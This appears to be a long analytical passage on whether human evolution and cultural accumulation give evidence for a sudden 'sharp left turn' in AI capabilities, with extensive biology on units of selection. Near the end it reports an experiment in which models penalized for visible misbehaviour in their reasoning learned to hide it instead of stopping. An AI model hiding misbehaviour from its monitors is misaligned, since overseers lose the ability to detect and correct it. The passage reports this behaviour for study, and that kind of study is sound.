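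A commenter on Kulveit's post made roughly this defence, arguing that none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language, and that a civilization needs to gain knowledge faster than it loses it through death. Kulveit answered that language is the sort of invention that could appear suddenly. He said it is more like a piece of code than an increase in bandwidth, and that it enables many other things, such as coordinating a hunt.

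He also describes how a jump could happen in a species that already had plenty of capacity to transmit knowledge. In an imaginary world, anyone who exactly repeats the 128 bits of the first cultural message can cast a spell that increases their fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors might have been able to memorize 128 bits a million years before anyone stumbled on the right ones. The jump would then have been sudden, even though their capacity to transmit knowledge had not grown.

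Kulveit's more realistic candidate for the cause of the jump is the point at which ideas began to spread faster than they died out. Suppose 100 people know a song, and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, about 12 people know it, but at an average of 1.1, about 670 do. Once many ideas spread at a rate above 1, they compete and combine, and culture becomes a second evolutionary search that runs in many brains at once and continues after those people die. Kulveit attributes the discovery of fire, versatile language and trade between specialists to this search. A small change in how well people learn can push an idea past the threshold, so this account leaves more room for a sudden jump than Pope's does.

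Kulveit treats culture as a separate optimizer, and its products can work against genetic fitness. Mowshowitz gives the example of monastic orders, which discourage their members from having children. In the past such cultures limited their own size, but he argues that culture now changes too fast for reproduction to constrain it, and that many more people belong to cultures with low birth rates. However, Kulveit warns that the relation between a brain and its culture is very different from that between a training process and the model it produces.

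Biological evidence may never show which account is right. Kulveit estimates that human genes have evolved for about ten thousand generations in environments shaped by culture, so human children's ability to learn far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do could be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are tamer than wolves because people bred them to be, not because tameness was latent in their wild ancestors.

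### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes agrees with Pope that culture matters, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he argues that Pope covers only the first of its three ingredients: people produce ideas and pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building new ideas on those that survive. Natural selection has the same three ingredients, with mutations in place of ideas. Language models already take in an enormous amount of human knowledge, so they resemble humans more than other animals on the first ingredient, and Pope expects no jump. Byrnes thinks a jump could come when AI systems acquire the other two.

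Without selection, cultural transmission spreads nonsense as readily as knowledge. Byrnes gives the example of the misleading AI-generated pictures that flooded image searches. In a healthy science, by contrast, scientists remove refuted ideas from textbooks, and the next generation learns from the corrected editions.

Experiments on cumulative culture confirm that selection matters. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution* (2026) describes studies in which people designed baskets to carry rice or wheels to roll down a track. Participants tended to copy designs that promised better results, so the designs improved from one group of learners to the next. Improvement is slower when results are unreliable or slow to arrive. As the title indicates, appealing solutions can persist even when they work badly.

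Selection can work by experiment, as when a cook tastes the soup, or by judgement, as when the cook sees from the recipe that it contains far too much salt. Natural selection works entirely by experiment. Byrnes thinks human progress needs experiments but depends mainly on judgement, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. Pope, by contrast, expects an AI to have difficulty extending its abilities to a new field without collecting new data there.

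Researchers disagree about how much cumulative culture depends on understanding causes. According to OECS, people can improve a technology over generations without understanding why it works, as long as they copy whoever gets the best results. An AI system could therefore start to accumulate discoveries in fields with quick and reliable tests, such as programming, well before it had good judgement about military strategy or moral philosophy. Its capabilities would then rise more unevenly than the human precedent suggests.

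In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available AI system had all three ingredients to a significant degree. A model could correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction didn't permanently change the model. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof, so his claim is harder to defend for mathematics than for fields without such a check.

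### Open-endedness

The third ingredient has the most support from recent research. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and other forms of non-genetic inheritance. They concluded that other species also accumulate changes and copy them accurately, so neither ability is likely to explain human success. For instance, a new leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony. Over millions of years, the fungus passed down this way has become genetically different from its wild relatives.

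Bighorn sheep are a closer parallel to human learning. When conservationists moved sheep to places where people had wiped out the earlier herds, the newcomers did not migrate at first. Over decades and generations, the herds travelled further each spring and became better at reaching fresh grass higher up.

Morgan and Feldman argue that animal traditions like these eventually stop developing, whereas human culture has no known limit. The anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates the difference with nut cracking in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* Chimpanzees could gradually learn from one another which rocks work best, but anyone holding a rock in their fist can only hit so hard. Tying the rock to a stick allows harder blows and introduces the idea of a handle, which also improves axes and spears.

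Morgan suspects that the difference lies in how people plan. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), he describes making breakfast for his sons, which involves fetching pots, measuring ingredients, cooking and serving, each with its own smaller steps. Other animals may be unable to imagine such long sequences or to set goals within goals.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, Pope has identified something necessary but not what set humans apart, and Byrnes's account fits better. Their explanation also gives the brain a causal role again, because a modest change that let people nest one goal inside another could have had unlimited consequences. This is closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind, but it is still a hypothesis. The animal evidence is also disputed. OECS notes that supposed cases of cumulative culture in animals lack the sustained growth in complexity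 found in humans, and that researchers have no agreed definition of "cumulative". Under a strict enough definition, cumulative culture is still uniquely human.

### Christiano's changing target

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, offered a different explanation five years before Pope's essay. Selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at finding food, winning fights and raising young, and hardly acted on their ability to design technology or accumulate culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology and culture, but selection did not favour them. Once these abilities began to improve fitness in human ancestors, selection quickly favoured such changes.

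Selection also doesn't favour traits for benefits that arrive much later. Knowledge may let a whole species take over the world a thousand generations later, but an individual gains little from teaching a neighbour. Christiano concludes that a process smoothly improves whatever it optimizes, while everything else can change abruptly. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to grow continuously.

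Neither Pope nor Christiano expects a human-style jump in AI, but they would look for different warning signs. Pope would worry about a process that repeatedly learns a great deal and then discards what it learned. Christiano's argument gives more reason to worry about an ability that nobody has been trying to improve and that suddenly turns out to be valuable.

The chimpanzee experiment gives Christiano's explanation some support. Fourteen chimpanzees could learn a fairly complicated skill from others, but most of the animals tested could not. Chimpanzees therefore have some of the abilities culture requires, to differing degrees. Selection could act on these differences if they are partly genetic, which the experiment didn't test.

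*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, assigns a 45 per cent probability to the view that other species lack advanced culture mainly because selection did not directly favour it. It assigns 40 per cent to the view that culture was of little use to animals with weaker mental and social abilities, and 15 per cent to the view that it was too complex for them to evolve. These are admittedly rough guesses, but the second view matters because it would make a jump possible even if selection had favoured culture all along.

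Steady progress in individual brains can produce a steep rise in what a culture retains, because each equal gain in copying accuracy extends a skill's survival by more than the last. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 learners, counting the one who gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it survives for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100.

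The critique also doubts that AI developers will avoid oversights like evolution's. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers who had never seen a culture would probably not have predicted how much culture would help chimpanzees. If a neglected idea works better with more computing power, finding it late makes the jump larger, because developers can immediately apply it with everything they have built in the meantime. Developers may also train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work. Training would then not directly improve the usefulness they care about.

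Christiano replies to the last point that such mismatches happen in individual training runs but not across the whole field, where another team usually notices what one team has missed. This is reasonable to expect when many teams compete and publish, but less so if only a few companies can afford the largest experiments or if everyone relies on the same tests.

### Other shortcuts for AI

Pope allows for a fast rise in AI capabilities through two routes. AI systems could do AI research, or they could collect new training data for themselves, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Developers could also study both routes in existing systems first.

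Mowshowitz replies that these repeat the human shortcut. Working out better ways to teach is research on how to train people, and writing a textbook is making training data. He also doubts that the effect would be small, because an AI that could do a human researcher's work would do it faster and in many copies, which might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, and he expects the next transition to take years at most.

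Pope accepts some similarity, especially for training data. But he says a fast rise in capabilities is a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails, and he sees no reason why either route would cause that failure by itself. Mowshowitz expects any large enough increase in capability to break the known alignment methods.

AI could also get its boost from human culture. A reader of Pope's essay suggested that everything on the internet may become far more useful to an AI once it understands enough to tell good arguments from bad ones and combine them reliably. Early humans had to build up their culture slowly after they became able to use it, but this AI would have a culture that already exists. Another reader thought the gain would be gradual if developers used each generation of models to select the training data for the next.

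Mowshowitz could be right that AI research will produce a jump even if Pope is right that evolution is no evidence for one. Humans have not been able to redesign their own brains. Soares took this as a sign that an AI would not need to redesign itself either. Pope infers instead that AI systems that improve AI would be doing something new, and that experiments on current systems are a better guide to it than the history of our ancestors.

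## Whether biology settles which unit selection optimizes

Culture may explain why human abilities jumped, but natural selection built the brains that culture depends on. Whether those brains diverged from their target depends on what selection was optimizing, and TekhneMakre and Cannell disagreed about that. Biologists have argued about the "unit of selection" for more than half a century, partly because they used the phrase for several different things. Experiments can settle some of their disputes, which are factual, but others are about which of two equivalent descriptions to prefer.

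### Four questions about a herd of deer

Elisabeth Lloyd's *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) begins with a herd in which the faster deer escape predators and leave more offspring. Lloyd separates four questions that biologists have asked about such cases.

| Question | Term for the answer | In the herd |
|---|---|---|
| What does reproduction copy? | Replicator | Gene variants that affect speed |
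| What deals with the environment as a whole, so that some variants leave more copies than others? | Interactor | Individual deer |
| What has the adaptations? | Manifestor of adaptation | Individual deer, which have the fast legs |
| What benefits in the long run? | Beneficiary | Gene variants, according to Richard Dawkins, because every deer dies |

Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, introduced the term "replicator" and called an organism such as a deer a "vehicle" for its genes. The philosopher David Hull replaced "vehicle" with "interactor". Dawkins never denied that predators catch deer, not genes, so biologists who say selection acts on genes and those who say it acts on deer can agree about everything that happens in a herd. The gene-level version of the evolution analogy needs both answers anyway, because gene variants compete only through the survival and reproduction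 of the people who carry them.

Disputes about *levels of selection* are usually about interactors. In principle, the interactor could be a single chromosome, an organism, a group or a whole species, and which one it is affects what evolves.

Cannell's species score is closest to an answer about beneficiaries, because it measures who ended up with the most copies. Lloyd considers the view that species or lineages are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution, and reports finding no author who holds it. Cannell's score can still be legitimate, but he can't claim that he took it from biology.

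Having adaptations is also different from being an interactor. Selection made dark peppered moths common, but they already existed, so it built nothing new. In Darwin's finches, selection accumulated changes until the birds had kinds of beak that their ancestors lacked. Lloyd thinks that biologists argued at cross purposes about groups for decades because many of them assumed that selection between groups must produce adaptations like these beaks. The human brain is also an adaptation of this kind, so the analogy requires competition between species to have done a good part of building it, not just that species sometimes outcompete one another.

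### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

TekhneMakre's imaginary gene A, which helps its carriers but harms everyone, shows why the level matters. Suppose that carriers leave 1.1 times as many offspring as non-carriers, and that everyone's output is multiplied by 1 − p/2, where p is the gene's relative frequency. For simplicity, each organism has one copy of the gene or none, and passes on what it has. In the next generation the frequency is

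1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p).

The harm cancels out of this formula because it reduces the top and the bottom by the same factor. If 10 per cent of the population carry the gene now, 0.11 / 1.01, or about 10.9 per cent, will carry it in the next generation. The gene keeps spreading however much damage it does. Once everyone has it, each organism leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as many offspring as before the gene appeared. If the population used to replace itself exactly, it now shrinks by 45 per cent a generation, and a million organisms become about 2,500 in ten generations.

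Gene B works the other way round. Suppose its carriers leave 0.9 times as many offspring as non-carriers, while everyone's number of offspring is multiplied by 1 + p/2, where p is the proportion of carriers. If everyone had the gene, the population would grow by 35 per cent a generation (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). But if 10 per cent have it, that share falls to about 9.1 per cent in one generation, and the gene eventually dies out.

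In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre added that this result depends on the species' niche having a fixed size, and that selection comes closer to favouring a larger total while the species still has room to grow. This concession seems unnecessary, because the harm cancels out whether the population is growing or shrinking.

A reader objected that a *gene drive* would count as a triumph on this measure. A gene drive is a variant that gets into more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread even if it harms every animal that carries it. TekhneMakre's side accepted this and pointed out that a lot of DNA in many species behaves similarly. The consequence isn't absurd, because such genes do spread.

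The t-allele in house mice is a well-studied example. A male with one copy passes it to far more than half of his young, but males with two copies are sterile. In work published in 1960 and 1962, Richard Lewontin and L. C. Dunn found selection at three levels. The allele outcompeted the normal allele within males that carried both, sterile males lost out to fertile ones, and whole groups died out because the females had only sterile males to mate with. Even George Williams, the biologist who did most to discredit group selection in the 1960s, accepted the last as a real case of group selection.

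Cannell's reply about gene A, that the groups it ruins lose out to others, relies on this kind of process. He pointed out that a species consists of many local populations with limited movement between them, so selection can act on these populations too. He cited organisms' defences against retroviruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) as protections that evolved at this larger scale.

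Those defences are poor evidence for his claim, because selection between groups isn't needed to explain them. An animal whose genome is full of parasitic DNA tends to leave fewer offspring than its neighbours, so ordinary selection favours any other gene that suppresses the parasite. One of Cannell's critics made the same point about gene drives. Selection within the group doesn't favour suppressing gene A, because an organism that did so would lose its 10 per cent advantage while everyone shared the benefit. Only competition between groups could stop the gene.

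### The strength of selection between groups

How much such competition can achieve is a factual question on which biologists have disagreed. John Maynard Smith thought it needed small groups, little migration between them and the rapid extinction of groups in which a selfish variant appeared. Later work relaxed these conditions. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, models from before 1978 assumed that migrants from all groups mixed before founding new ones, which removes most of the differences between groups. If the founders of each new group come from a single old group, the differences last longer and selection between groups can have a greater effect. Human bands that split along family lines might have fitted this second assumption better.

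For years, breeders had selected individual hens for improvements in egg-laying of about 1 per cent, but fighting in the cages killed many hens and the gains had stopped. A hen that lays well in a crowded cage may do so partly by bullying the others. In an experiment, William Muir instead selected whole groups whose members got along comparatively well, and egg production rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations. Lloyd also cites field studies that found selection at several levels to be far more common in nature than biologists had expected.

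The hens show that a population can respond strongly to selection between groups. But a human breeder was selecting among cages of hens, so the result is weak evidence of how often one large population replaces another in nature. Cannell's measure requires selection to act on units as large as species, where the evidence is weakest. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates the turnover of individuals as high and that of species as "very low". Selection among individuals has acted over roughly 250,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines separated some six million years ago. Known fossils from the human side in that period represent only a few dozen species that could have replaced one another.

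One of Cannell's defenders replied that selection between species has always existed, since some ancestral species, such as the ancestor of the mammals, left many more descendant species than others. Palaeontologists who study this selection have found, for example, that a sea snail species' geographic range affects its fate. Selection between species can determine which kinds of animal are common, but it has too few rounds to assemble a brain piece by piece.

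David Sloan Wilson is a prominent defender of group selection, and even his view puts the burden of proof on Cannell. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, he writes that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. If the human brain contains safeguards that evolved to keep the species going, there must have been enough competition between species or large populations to produce them. Neither Cannell's post nor his dialogue with TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, gives evidence that there was.

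### One change in several descriptions

Even when biologists agree about what happened, they can describe it at more than one level. Suppose two groups of 100 animals contain 80 and 20 altruists. Each animal's fitness (here, its average number of offspring) is 1 plus twice the share of altruists in its group, and helping lowers an altruist's fitness by 0.2. Offspring resemble their parents.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
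|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Others at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Others in the next generation | 52 | 112 | 164 |
| Share of altruists, before and after | 80% to 78.7% | 20% to 17.6% | 50% to 56.8% |

The proportion of altruists falls within each group but rises overall. This is possible because the group with more altruists produces 244 offspring, while the other produces 136.

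The *Price equation*, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits the change in two:

change in share = Cov(W, P) / W̄ + E(W × ΔP) / W̄

Here P is the share of altruists in a group, W is the group's average fitness, W̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and ΔP is the change in P within the group. The first term measures how strongly a group's fitness varies with its share of altruists. The group fitnesses, 2.44 and 1.36, each differ from the average of 1.9 by 0.54, and the groups' shares of altruists each differ from the average of 0.5 by 0.3. The first term is therefore 0.54 × 0.3 / 1.9, or about +0.085. The second term, the average change within the groups weighted by their fitness, is about −0.017. Together they give the overall rise of 0.068. In this description, selection between groups favoured altruism while selection within groups opposed it.

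A biologist who prefers to treat genes as the unit of selection can explain the spread of altruism without referring to groups. If one gene variant makes an animal an altruist, each copy of that variant leaves 2.16 copies on average, while each copy of the rival variant leaves 1.64. The altruist variant is fitter, so it spreads.

A third description uses *kin selection*, the theory behind inclusive fitness. According to Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit, c is the cost and r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. In the example, the average altruist lives in a group with 68 per cent altruists, and the average non-altruist in one with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, serves as r, and b is 2, so rb is 0.72. Subtracting the cost of 0.2 leaves 0.52, which is the difference between 2.16 and 1.64.

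Stuart West and colleagues take agreements like this to mean that group selection explains nothing that kin selection can't. Lloyd sides with the biologists who reject that claim. Those biologists argue that models can predict the same gene frequencies and still leave out interactions between genes or make different assumptions about how groups form. The simple example has no such complications, so it can't settle the dispute, but it does show that "genes, not groups" can be a false choice.

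The split between levels isn't always a plain fact either, because it can depend on the method used. *Contextual analysis*, a rival to the Price equation, uses regression to estimate how fitness depends on an animal's own type and on the make-up of its group. For the same two groups, it gives about +0.095 for the group and −0.026 for the individual, while the Price equation gives +0.085 and −0.017, although the totals agree.

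The Price equation can also show selection between groups when the groups have no effect. Suppose the 80 animals in one group and the 20 in the other are fast runners that leave two offspring each, slow runners leave one, and group membership makes no difference. Fast runners rise from 50 to 66.7 per cent of the population. The equation still attributes 6 percentage points of that rise to differences between groups, because one group happened to start with more fast runners. Contextual analysis correctly attributes none of it to the groups. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, contextual analysis does better in most cases of selection at several levels, but the Price equation may be more useful for some cases of selection among genes, and neither method separates the causes properly every time.

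### Sober and Lewontin's objection

In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober and Lewontin argued that a gene's average fitness can be an artefact of how it is calculated. Their main example was a gene whose carriers do best with two different variants, as with sickle-cell anaemia. In regions with malaria, a person with one sickle-cell variant has some protection, a person with two has a serious disease, and a person with none is vulnerable to malaria.

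*Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* simplifies such a case by giving mixed individuals (Aa) a fitness of 1 and both uniform types (AA and aa) a fitness of 1 − s. Suppose s is 0.2 and A makes up 70 per cent of the gene copies. With random mating, a copy of A is paired with another A 70 per cent of the time, so its average fitness is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. The average for a is 0.94, so a becomes more common. At 50 per cent each, both variants have an average fitness of 0.9 and their frequencies stop changing.

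Yet half of the newborns in every generation are still AA or aa, and these still leave 20 per cent fewer offspring. Selection among organisms continues at full strength while the gene-level figures show no difference. Sober and Lewontin concluded that the figures record the result of selection but not its cause, which is the combination of variants each organism carries. The altruists' fitness of 2.16 doesn't identify a cause either. If the 380 offspring formed a single group, altruists would have a fitness of 1.94 and the others 2.14, and the altruists' share would fall from 56.8 to 54.4 per cent. The variant would be unchanged, but altruists would no longer benefit from living mostly among other altruists.

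The philosophers Kim Sterelny, Philip Kitcher and Kenneth Waters defended the gene-level description by treating everything around a gene as part of its environment, including the variant next to it. Variant A has a fitness of 1 beside an a and 0.8 beside another A, so the gene has a definite effect in each environment and nothing is averaged away. Groups can be treated the same way, with "among many altruists" as one more environment for a gene. These *pluralists* concluded that several descriptions of the same selection can be equally correct, and that asking for the real unit is "an exercise in muddled metaphysics".

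Lloyd replies in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* that a biologist must first find out whether partners or groups make a difference in order to know which environments to list, and that this is the question about interactors. Gene-level models of the t-allele include the extinction of mouse groups because Lewontin and Dunn had discovered that groups were dying out.

The pluralists show that someone can describe everything in terms of genes without getting any fact wrong, but Lloyd shows that such a description doesn't reveal the facts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) likewise says that taking a gene's-eye view doesn't settle the level of selection, because selection at many levels can be seen that way.

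TekhneMakre states that selection promotes genes which increase their relative frequency. This is true of gene A, the altruists' gene and the t-allele, and it would still be true if selection had acted mainly between groups. The statement is therefore very safe, but too general to be very informative about what selection targets. TekhneMakre's further claim, that most of the selection that designed humans took place within the human lineage, is more informative.

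### Organisms as fitness maximizers

The usual form of the argument, as in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, compares people's motives with inclusive genetic fitness, which is a property of organisms. This fits how many biologists work. Behavioural ecologists often assume that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, though it need not have that aim, and then ask which of its options would do that best.

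Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to give this practice a mathematical foundation. His "Formal Darwinism" project connects equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use to describe a person choosing the best available option. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) defends the more modest idea that selection is a process of improvement, and leaves maximization for later work. He relies on Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem, which states that the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes. Because a variance can't be negative, this part of the change never lowers average fitness.

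Gene A is consistent with this claim, even though average fitness falls as the gene spreads. When 10 per cent of the population carry the gene, carriers leave 1.045 offspring and non-carriers 0.95, an average of 0.9595. In the next generation 10.9 per cent carry it. If carriers and non-carriers kept the same fitnesses, the average would rise to 0.9603, and Fisher's theorem is about this small increase. But the extra copies also lower everyone's fitness, so the actual average falls to 0.9558. Grafen doesn't count this second change as natural selection, because it happens after selection has acted and selection has no foresight. His distinction is coherent, but a species could "improve" in this sense in every generation until it died out.

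The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a maximization principle with real biological meaning. He distinguishes claims about what individual organisms do from claims about a population's average fitness, which fail in many models. In 1964 Patrick Moran described a case with two genes in which average fitness falls over time and evolution stops far from any peak in average fitness. When an organism's fitness depends on how common its type is, a population can settle where fitness is at a minimum.

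The claim about individuals holds up better, because once everyone carries gene A, an organism with it leaves 0.55 offspring, while a mutant without it would leave only 0.5. Each organism is doing the best it can given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, even though all of them would be better off if nobody had the gene. So even if organisms are excellent fitness maximizers, their species may not do well.

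Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for the individual claim too, because the population stabilizes with many people who don't have the fittest combination. Peter Hammerstein answers by comparing evolution to a streetcar, which may make several temporary stops before the last one. A later mutation might, for instance, put both variants on one chromosome, so parents could pass on the useful pair together. Birch doubts that theory alone can establish a universal principle. He recommends looking for conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, then showing that they held for a particular trait.

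Nobody has demonstrated this for human motives in general. The argument about AI doesn't require it, since it only requires that selection favoured motives that raised fitness. But without such a demonstration, Pope could still be right that the mismatch between human rewards and genetic fitness was there from the start.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, says in a 2018 book that it makes sense to treat an evolved thing as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. A deer largely meets this condition, since its legs, eyes and stomach all help it survive and reproduce. A male mouse with the t-allele fails it in one respect, because the trait that favours the allele in his sperm can leave his sons sterile. A species in which gene A is spreading fails it more badly, because its members' traits work against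 the species' survival.

Humans can meet Okasha's condition without wanting to spread their genes. Hunger, lust and love for children are different desires, but in ancestral conditions all three mostly served reproduction. A biologist can therefore treat a forager as an agent whose goal is fitness, meaning that the forager's traits together promoted it. Soares correctly says that no forager had that goal, because he is describing what foragers wanted. The divergence inference depends on what they wanted, and on the fact that those desires served reproduction less well once conditions changed.

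### What the analogy needs from biology

Whether to describe human evolution in terms of genes or organisms is largely a matter of convention. Soares and TekhneMakre can use either, because in both descriptions differences in reproduction among our ancestors produced human brains, and people have goals other than reproduction. A larger role for selection between bands would change details, and might explain why people are so loyal to their groups. But the gene variants behind that loyalty would still have spread by leaving more copies, and loyal people aren't trying to copy their genes.

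Cannell's version depends more on biology, at least when he says that evolution gave the brain layers of protection against alignment failures. If those layers exist to protect the species, selection among species or other large populations must have been strong enough to build them, and the evidence suggests that it wasn't. He can instead claim only that humans became very numerous rather than dying out, which is true whatever the unit of selection is. But gene A shows that selection within a species does not guarantee such an outcome, so humanity's success is weak evidence that such selection tends to make a species succeed.

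Sotala's preference for traits over fitness is mostly a choice of description, since both sides accept the same account of which moths bred and why. The inference to a sudden jump in AI capabilities hardly depends on the unit of genetic selection. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. His claim is about what happened to people's learning when they died, and its truth doesn't depend on which level of selection built their brains.

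## What plays the part of genes, organisms and cultures in AI development

Human ancestors passed on their genes, but most of what they had learned died with them until culture preserved some of it. Finding counterparts to genes and culture in AI requires asking what each process that shapes AI systems passes on and what it discards. Three processes could take the place of natural selection: gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights; researchers' choices of architectures (the layouts of networks) and training methods; and competition between models for users and funding. All three run at once, and each has its own kind of inheritance.

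| Outer process | What it passes on | What it loses | What a human-style jump would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on weights | All the weights, slightly changed | What a model works out during a session, unless training uses the record | Models begin to keep what they work out |
| Researchers choosing methods | Code, data and know-how | The old weights, when developers train a new model from scratch | New models start with much of what old ones learned |
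| Competition among models | Whatever successors and rivals copy from successful models | Models that nobody uses or builds on | Systems that copy and improve themselves outpace the people choosing among them |

### What survives from one step to the next

Gradient descent loses the least of what has been learned, since a model doesn't have to relearn grammar before it learns chemistry. A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* described what a network would need for gradient descent to repeat the human pattern. Some weights, playing the part of DNA, would change about a billion times more slowly than the others. Training would periodically reset the fast weights. The jump would come when some of what the fast weights had learned began to survive the resets, but nobody trains networks this way.

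If researchers' choices play the part of natural selection, as in Byrnes's genome-as-code mapping, a training run corresponds to a lifetime. The same reader suggested that culture would then correspond to one generation of models preparing good training data for the next, which developers already have models do. This practice probably can't transform AI as much as culture transformed humans, because even a language model trained from scratch learns from an enormous written culture, whereas the first humans to pass on knowledge had hardly any to start with.

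Researchers also pass on their safety methods. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to spread training across many small machines, and expected none of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. Developers who gave a model a database to search might have to adjust how it learns from human ratings, but wouldn't have to invent a new method. He made an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, and suggested testing randomly chosen pairs. His list offers some reassurance about improvements that people make one at a time, but less about a period when AI researchers make hundreds of changes in a month.

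Another reader argued that Pope had looked for the human pattern at the wrong level. Across the field, many organisations start training runs, often with objectives that don't mention human values. Other developers copy the methods that do best on benchmarks, and investors fund them. This outer selection does billions of times less optimization than the training runs, and some developers don't test a model thoroughly until training ends.

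Pope replied that he doesn't expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than everyone before it. The reader answered that a better algorithm could produce important new abilities without such an increase. Pope agreed that this was more likely but said it wouldn't be the mechanism behind the human jump. By the end, they disagreed much less about what AI might do than about whether human evolution is a reason to expect it.

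### Pope's three conditions

In 2023, Pope wrote that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, an AI developer would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer optimizer, and let it run without supervision or intervention. Human brains met the equivalent conditions, since their reward circuits contain no concept of genetic fitness, they learn far faster than selection changes genes, and selection doesn't stop someone from learning a habit that will leave them childless. Pope suggested that developers who worried they had built such a system by accident should look for a part that updates itself about a billion times more often than the process training it.

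Pope thought developers had no reason to build a system whose inner learning process used a billion times more computing power than the outer process that shaped it. His evidence came partly from *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, an outer loop searches for good starting weights, and an inner loop learns each new task from them. The inner loop used only 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation, or even the whole loop. Pope also cited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. OpenAI had predicted parts of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and he doubted that all the preliminary tuning had used as much computing power as the final training run.

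That was good evidence in 2023 that developers gained little from inner loops that use a lot of compute. Since then, they have found inner processes that are worth the compute.

### Long reasoning

Models now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the chains that succeed. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether this should make people take the evolution analogy more seriously again, since very long chains on hard problems seemed to meet all three conditions. Another reader, who had stopped using the analogy because of the essay, thought these chains didn't meet them. Training can change a model's weights in response to what a chain contains, whereas an animal's offspring don't inherit its experiences through their genes. A model also doesn't start from nothing after each chain, so it keeps whatever it has learned about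 human values.

The condition about human values is partly met. A reward for correct answers in mathematics doesn't measure them. The model has already learned a great deal about them from text before this training starts, but it may not act on them.

Whether reasoning involves a billionfold imbalance depends on whether one counts steps or computation. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at problems before each change to its weights, and each attempt is 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model then takes 100 million steps of reasoning for every step of learning, which is within about a factor of ten of the 1.2 billion brain updates Pope counted in a human generation. But by a common rule of thumb, learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so learning uses more computation than reasoning does.

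The more important difference is that a useful trick found during reasoning can go straight into the weights, because when a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, training makes its steps more likely in future. Long reasoning restores a fast process inside a slow one, but without the loss of learning between generations that made the human jump so large.

Supervision is the least secure of the differences. The reader who rejected the comparison expected developers to replace written reasoning with internal representations, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. Training could still shape such reasoning, but people would find it much harder to read. Readable reasoning can also mislead people. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their reasoning.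 Under enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

### Memory and models that teach models

A model with fixed weights can still keep what it learns by writing notes that it or other models read later. In September 2026, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They found the proof in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours checking it in the proof language Lean. Within that project, the agents had all three of Byrnes's ingredients for cultural progress.

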